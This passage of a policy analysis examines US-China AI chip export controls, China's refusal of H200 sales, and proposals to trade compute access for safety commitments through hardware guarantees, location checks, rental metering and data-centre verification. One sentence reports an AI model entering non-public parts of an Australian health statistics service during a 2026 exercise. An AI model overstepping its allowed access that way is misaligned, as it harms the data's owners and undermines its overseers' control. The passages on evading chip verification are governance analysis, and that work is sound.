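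Less knowledge also flows in the other direction. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in fields under US restrictions, compared with other fields. An American company that can't sell a product in China has less reason to patent it there. This makes dependence harder to rebuild later, because American companies lose their sales staff, local partners and patents along with the orders.

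### What the refusals add

The refusals of 2025 and 2026 count heavily against the idea that offering China older chips would stop it from switching to domestic ones. Beijing kept promoting domestic chips even after Washington offered the much better H200. Tang and Tran concluded before the first deliveries that the sales did not appear to be altering China's push for domestic technology. By the time Trump agreed to sell the H200, Beijing had already switched to encouraging chips from Huawei and its local rivals, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report.

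But these were poor tests of the strongest form of Huang's argument. The offers came after three years of controls, and Washington had already withdrawn the H20 once. The H200 came with a cap, a tariff and American testing. Tang and Tran point out that each added condition gives Beijing another reason to rely on its own computing power and may shorten the period in which American companies have influence.

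No one knows what an early, large and reliable offer would have done. The closest case is the period before Washington cut off ZTE in 2018, when Chinese companies could buy almost any chip they wanted. Open supply kept most customers with foreign suppliers, and Huang puts Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market before the controls at about 95 percent. But Beijing still set up the Big Fund and aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips. That period may support Huang's case for selling, or it may suggest that Beijing would sooner or later have used quotas to make its companies switch.

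Washington could not easily make such an offer now. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China the door "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit. A president who wanted to promise China a steady supply would have to persuade Beijing that the promise would survive the next Congress. A refusal today would be little evidence of how Beijing would have responded before 2018.

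## Trading compute for safety commitments

Some researchers want to use control over chips to do more than slow China or keep it dependent. They would offer computing power to countries that agree to develop AI safely and withhold it from those that don't. China's refusals are a serious problem for these plans because most assume the buyer wants the chips. Plans that offer high-bandwidth memory, or that limit the United States as well as China, look more promising.

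### What each proposal would exchange

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe, is the best-known plan for trading compute for safety commitments. Member countries would hold their own most advanced AI developers to a common safety standard and coordinate export controls so that non-members could not build or obtain dangerous systems. Members that gain most from AI would share the benefits with the others, for example through subsidised access to models, dedicated computing capacity or cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from the best chips and software. The United States and its allies would form the core, since they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

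Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes a different trade, in which the reward is mainly AI's benefits to a country's health and economy rather than chips. A coalition of democracies would build a lead in AI, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and then share those benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei hopes that even the adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the contest and taking the same offer.

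Two treaty drafts from 2025 pair limits with access. One is the Secure Chips Agreement, and the other is a much stricter draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The institute's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, probably less than DeepSeek used for V3, and require monitoring of large groups of chips. Members could keep using existing AI, while outsiders would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

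Other proposals would build the conditions into the chip. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a chip function that lets someone verify or limit where or how the chip is used. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests an "operating license", under which a security module would stop the chip from working unless its owner regularly obtained a new digital key from the manufacturer or a regulator. The chip could also prove facts about a job, such as how much computation a training run used, without revealing the data. In return, the US government could license exports more freely.

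*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. That processor could certify that a model stayed below a compute limit, or refuse to run a job that broke an agreed rule. It might need a software update every three months to keep working, and each change to the rules could require approval from a group of states. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more secure version of this licensing, in which thousands of small blocks spread through the chip each check for permission.

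US bills would require much less. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose among several methods, including on-site audits and location checks. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic", so owners could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrived. In November, Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence act.

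A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. A chip that had been moved from Johor to Shenzhen would take at least about 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A fast reply shows that a chip has not been smuggled, but not what it is doing.

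| Proposal | What the buyer gets | What the buyer accepts | If the buyer declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Chips, plus aid for poorer members | Safety rules for its developers, joint export controls | No frontier chips or software |
| Amodei's coalition | A share of AI's benefits | Support for the coalition, and for rivals an end to competition | A stronger coalition against it |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Looser export controls | Assurances that others can verify | Controls stay |
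| Draft superintelligence treaty | Continued use of existing AI | A cap on training, monitored data centres | No chips or chipmaking equipment |
| CNAS's operating licences | Easier export approval | Chips that stop without a current key | Controls stay |
| Flexible guarantees | Proof that others keep their promises | Rules that the chip itself can enforce | Others may not limit themselves either |
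| Chip Security Act | The chips it could already buy | Location checks or audits | No chips |

### What the buyer must want, and for how long

In the bargaining model, the most a government would give for unlimited chip imports is C = A − D − pL, where A is its gain from the chips, D is the value of a protected home market, and pL is the expected loss from a later cut-off. A proposal that offers chips in exchange for a safety commitment can work only if C is larger than what the government loses by making the commitment.

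For most H200s, C seems to have been negative in 2026. Beijing let in about an eighth of what the US cap would have allowed, even though Washington was not asking for anything on safety. A safety condition would have made the offer worse. Chinese companies had ordered plenty of the chips, but their government had turned them down. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nonetheless spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

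Even a buyer that accepts has to go on wanting the chips for as long as the commitment matters. Suppose A starts at 100 and falls by 15 a year as domestic chips catch up, D stays at 30 and pL at 40, and keeping the safety promise costs the buyer 10 a year:

| Year | A | C | C after the cost of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 70 | 0 | −10 |

By the third year, the buyer does better by breaking the promise and giving up the chips. A supplier could keep A high by offering its newest chips each year, but that would give a rival far more computing power than Washington has been willing to sell. If the supplier offers only older chips, the commitment will probably lapse when AI has become more capable and the commitment matters more.

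Expulsion is also a weak threat against a country that has already refused the chips. The country would still lose access to foreign cloud services and models, which Chinese companies use. O'Keefe acknowledged that if China succeeded in building an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened unless China joined. Petrie and colleagues also note that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave their scheme by producing chips without the guarantees. China could start now, since Huawei already makes such chips.

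Refusal causes a different problem for CNAS's plan, which depends on Nvidia and other chip companies paying to develop the security features. The government would reward them with promises about future export markets, including easier licences for lower-risk customers in China. Those promises are worth little if Beijing keeps the chips out. Nvidia now expects no data-centre computing revenue from China, so it has hardly any reason to pay for a feature that would help it sell there.

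Whether or not China wants American chips, Amodei's plan requires it to stay far enough behind for long enough that giving up the contest looks attractive. Each improvement in China's domestic chips makes that less likely.

Countries without chipmakers are much better candidates for any of these deals. For Saudi Arabia, D is close to zero and A is large, because Huawei has few chips to spare. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage for deals with geopolitical swing states. CNAS (2025) wanted Washington to keep supplying data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards. Such deals can reduce smuggling and keep powerful models secure, but they do little about safety at the Chinese companies that train the strongest models outside the United States.

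### Built-in controls and the fear of a cut-off

An operating licence would let a supplier stop chips that the buyer has already installed, as well as new deliveries. In the model, that raises L. If L went from 80 to 140, the first example would become:

C = 100 − 30 − (0.5 × 140) = 0

The buyer would no longer give anything for the chips. CNAS reasonably answers that controls inside the chip would let Washington drop its broad export bans and act only against particular violators, which could make a general cut-off less likely. But to bring C back to 30, the buyer would have to lower its estimate of p from 50 to about 29 percent even as the supplier gained a new way to hurt it.

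Beijing's complaint about backdoors suggests that it drew the opposite conclusion. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 less than three months after Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's remote shutdown technology was mature. If Nvidia's denial of backdoors was true, the proposal alone was enough to prompt the objection. The complaint may have been partly a pretext for protecting Huawei, in which case removing the features would not bring the orders back. Even then, the bill gave officials who wanted to block imports a security argument against companies that wanted the chips.

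The bill's supporters have tried to calm this fear. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, points out that the text does not require a kill switch or anything that would hinder a chip's performance. It says location checks would run on software the chip's owner controls, would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, and could be added through a software update.

That last advantage is also a drawback, because a chip that can gain a location check after the sale might gain other functions the same way. Nvidia's industry association publicly called the measures potentially infeasible, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, "yeah, of course we can do this". A Chinese official who saw both statements would have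 little reason to trust the next assurance. CNAS promises that its system would involve no secret back doors, but Beijing has just as much reason to fear a publicly known control if Washington operates it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, try to solve this by taking the key away from any single country. Their suggestions include:

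- Rival blocs could jointly design the hardware and justify each choice to one another, which would make a hidden weakness harder to slip in.
- Each device could contain two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed.
- Each bloc could build the protective cases for the other's chips.
- Inspectors could take apart one device in every thousand.

Sampling is more likely to catch large-scale tampering than small-scale tampering. If a country tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If it tampered with 100, the chance would be under 10 percent. Cheating on a large training run would take many tampered devices, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might take only one.

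A simpler choice is to use the hardware only to verify claims, without enforcement. The supplier would then have no switch, and L would stay the same, but the supplier could not stop a violator directly.

None of this is available for the H200s that the US government has been offering. CNAS estimated that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build adequate security, and Petrie and colleagues expect their full system to take several years.

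### Atoms for Peace and India's reactors

O'Keefe took his title from Atoms for Peace, the offer President Eisenhower made at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States and other suppliers gave countries research reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, began inspecting some of the facilities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 turned this into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let inspectors account for their nuclear material, and most have kept these commitments. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology.

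India shows what can happen when a buyer breaks the deal. Canada supplied it with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India promised peaceful use but accepted no inspections. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. Canada then stopped its nuclear cooperation with India, and suppliers formed a group to coordinate their export rules.

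India responded by finishing a half-built Canadian power reactor itself and then building its own versions. The cut-off did not end its weapons programme, and India tested again in 1998. But going without foreign help slowed the growth of its nuclear power. Indian planners had hoped for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 and had less than 3,000.

India could build reactors, but it did not mine enough uranium to run them. By 2008 its plants were working at about half their capacity. That year supplier countries agreed to trade with it again. India kept its nuclear weapons but put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection in return for imported fuel.

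It is somewhat encouraging for compute leverage that India, after 34 years of import substitution, still made a concession to get uranium, which it could not produce in sufficient quantity. For China's AI industry, the nearest equivalent is high-bandwidth memory. The H200 looks more like the reactors, which India could build itself. The concession was also narrow, because the suppliers got inspections of civilian plants, a small sacrifice for India, and not the disarmament they had originally wanted.

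Chips fit the analogy badly in other respects. O'Keefe notes that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium and that nuclear inspections took decades to develop. A reactor needs fresh fuel, so a supplier can withhold the next load, whereas a chip runs for years without anything from its maker. An operating licence would make the chip depend on regular renewals, as a reactor depends on fuel, and this dependence appeals to suppliers and worries buyers. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they would find it much harder to check whether someone has kept a promise to test an AI model carefully.

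### Renting computing power by the hour

A supplier that rents out chips can cut off a customer even if the chips have no built-in licence module. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for renting in *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, a CNAS commentary. Large rentals to Chinese companies have needed licences since November 2026, and Washington could attach conditions to them.

A safety condition could work by metering a customer's chip-hours. An H200 does at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a customer with an allowance of 2.8 million chip-hours could not train a model with more than about 10^25 operations. To go above that, it might have to show the results of agreed safety tests. Providers would have to pool their records, since otherwise a customer could use a full allowance at each of several providers and combine the results.

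Using rented compute as leverage for safety commitments requires a service clearly better than the domestic alternative and a host country willing to enforce the terms. Washington had both to some degree in 2026, although the Megaspeed case showed how poorly it could identify the real users. The buyer's government also has less to lose from renting than from importing, because rented chips don't compete for space in its own data centres.

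Renting compute to Chinese companies cannot secure commitments about the models they train at home, or about what they do with a model after downloading its weights. Petrie and colleagues describe a way to encrypt the weights so that a model runs only on approved devices, but a Chinese developer is unlikely to train its best model on a service that won't let it take the model home. Beijing could also order its companies not to use the service, and American access to their training runs would give it a good reason to do so.

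### Memory and chipmaking equipment

In August 2025, days after Beijing questioned Nvidia about the H20, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. The two moves are consistent, since Huawei can make more chips with foreign memory but loses customers to foreign AI chips.

Small amounts of memory are worth a great deal to China. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung sold its last large batch there for about $200 a stack. At that price, a million stacks of this older type would cost about $200 million and supply 125,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, at eight stacks each. Those chips would do about as much arithmetic as 99,000 H200s, which would cost $2.7 billion. This assumes that Huawei could get enough processors from SMIC, but the price difference shows why memory would be a stronger offer than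 finished chips. In the model, A is high, and D is small because only Chinese memory makers such as CXMT would lose orders.

Memory also helps with timing. Every new AI chip uses some, so a supplier could ship a few months' worth at a time and stop if the buyer broke its promise. The buyer could undermine this by stockpiling, as Chinese firms did before the December 2024 controls. To prevent that, someone would have to count the chips Chinese factories finished and match shipments to that number.

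Chipmaking equipment is a riskier offer because the buyer secures most of a machine's value once engineers have installed it and learned to use it. A government that trades these machines for a five-year commitment gives up an advantage that would have outlasted the commitment.

The United States and its allies could still use relief from controls on high-bandwidth memory or advanced lithography as leverage, because China cannot replace either soon. South Korea would have to agree to relief on memory, and the Netherlands to relief on lithography. American politics are a larger obstacle, because Congress is considering tighter controls on equipment. Relief would also directly increase the number of AI chips China can make, so Washington would give up some of its ability to slow China in return for a commitment that China might not keep.

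### Limits that bind both sides

Rivals could also trade one commitment for another. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie list several limits that two rivals could both accept, such as a cap on the compute used to train a model or on each side's total data-centre capacity. They think governments could check a cap on total capacity by tracking chip production, without any special hardware. A more ambitious deal would give each side a veto over the other's largest training runs. Mutual vetoes would ease the fear of a cut-off somewhat, because a country that switched off its rival's chips could expect the same in return.

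Whether such a deal lasts depends on what each side expects from breaking it. Aarne and Petrie built a simple model of two blocs that can keep an agreement or race for dominance. They conclude that the agreement would probably hold if a defector's chance of winning were at most 75 percent, the chance of catastrophe without coordination were at least 10 percent, and winning were not much more than 1.5 times as valuable as the present balance of power.

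A simplified version shows how these numbers interact. Give the present balance a value of 1, and count both losing and catastrophe as 0. If c is the chance of catastrophe, w the chance of winning when no catastrophe occurs, and V the value of winning, then breaking the agreement is worth:

(1 − c) × w × V = 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01

That is almost exactly what keeping the deal is worth, so in this version these values would leave a government indifferent between keeping and breaking it. If it thought the chance of catastrophe was 30 percent, breaking the deal would be worth only 0.79. If it thought winning was three times as good as the present balance, breaking the deal would be worth about 2. The outcome depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is and how much it wants to win, and hardly at all on whether one buys the other's chips.

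The commitments Washington and Beijing have made look like small versions of this. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start new AI safety talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). They held the first dialogue in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That month Trump and Xi agreed to continue it, and the White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

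The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It isn't clear, for example, whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a case like the one OpenAI disclosed, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an exercise in June 2026.

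On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation using AI should begin without a human involved. Three days before the summit, Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips remained open. No report mentions a chip concession in return for the military agreement. Beijing evidently accepted the agreement because it saw some benefit in the rule itself, or because it gave up little by making the promise.

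Limits of this kind don't require leverage from chip sales, but the United States has to accept them too. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen meeting while Xi called for safety coordination. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Caps on compute would also not restrict better algorithms. Aarne and Petrie warn that a country with more chips could use them to run AI researchers that find such algorithms faster.

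### Checking any maker's chips

An agreement between rivals has to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for ways to check how a country uses thousands of chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the work a data centre declares is what it really does, and that no one has hidden other data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks, of which only the first relies on the chipmaker's own security features:

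| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records its own activity | Inspectors must trust the maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how hard the chips are working | Unsolved technical problems |
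| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Spying by people, computers or signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Sensors would let inspectors compare how much computation a data centre performs with how much its declared jobs require. For example, 100,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed perform about 3.4 × 10^24 operations a day. If the declared jobs explain only 2.4 × 10^24, the remaining 10^24 a day would be enough to finish a secret training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the declared jobs on their own computers to see whether the results matched.

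China's move to domestic chips makes it harder for outsiders to count the chips in the country. Nvidia's sales records give them a starting count, but for Huawei they have only estimates. Those for 2026 differ by hundreds of thousands of chips, enough to fill many hidden data centres. The obvious remedy would be to monitor the factories. Inspectors would have few sites to watch, because SMIC makes most of China's advanced chips, but Beijing would have to let them in.

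Baker and colleagues think the technical layers can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner. They are likely to be weakest in countries where the state can punish whistleblowers, although the group did study ways to protect whistleblowers.

Verification therefore does not depend on a particular supplier, but it requires the consent of the country being inspected. It can remove a government's objection that the other side would cheat, but it cannot give that government a reason to sign an agreement.

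### Refusal as a slowdown without a deal

Someone worried mainly about safety might welcome China's refusal. By the earlier estimate, keeping out the H200s in Hong Kong cut the computing power that China added in 2026 by about a third. If annual additions grow by two-thirds a year, as Huawei's output has, the shortfall equals nine or ten months of growth. A treaty that delayed Chinese developers by that much would count as a considerable success, and Washington got the delay without negotiating or having to check whether Beijing kept a promise.

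How much a slower China helps depends on what the leading developers do with the time gained. The most capable models are American, so a slower China reduces the danger from them only if American companies or officials feel able to be more careful. So far there is little sign that they do. In November, Bessent argued that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which would be a reason to keep racing even with a large lead.

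Slowing a developer down doesn't necessarily make it safer. A company that is short of chips may use less of its computing power for testing, because testing takes chips away from training. Less capable models can still do harm, and Bessent said that hackers were already using Chinese models in cyberattacks. The shortage doesn't make the developers of those models test them better or add safeguards.

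The slowdown may not last, so the two governments would make the best use of it by working out what the incident channel should cover and testing ways to inspect data centres full of Ascend chips. Both tasks will get harder as China's stock of uncounted chips grows.
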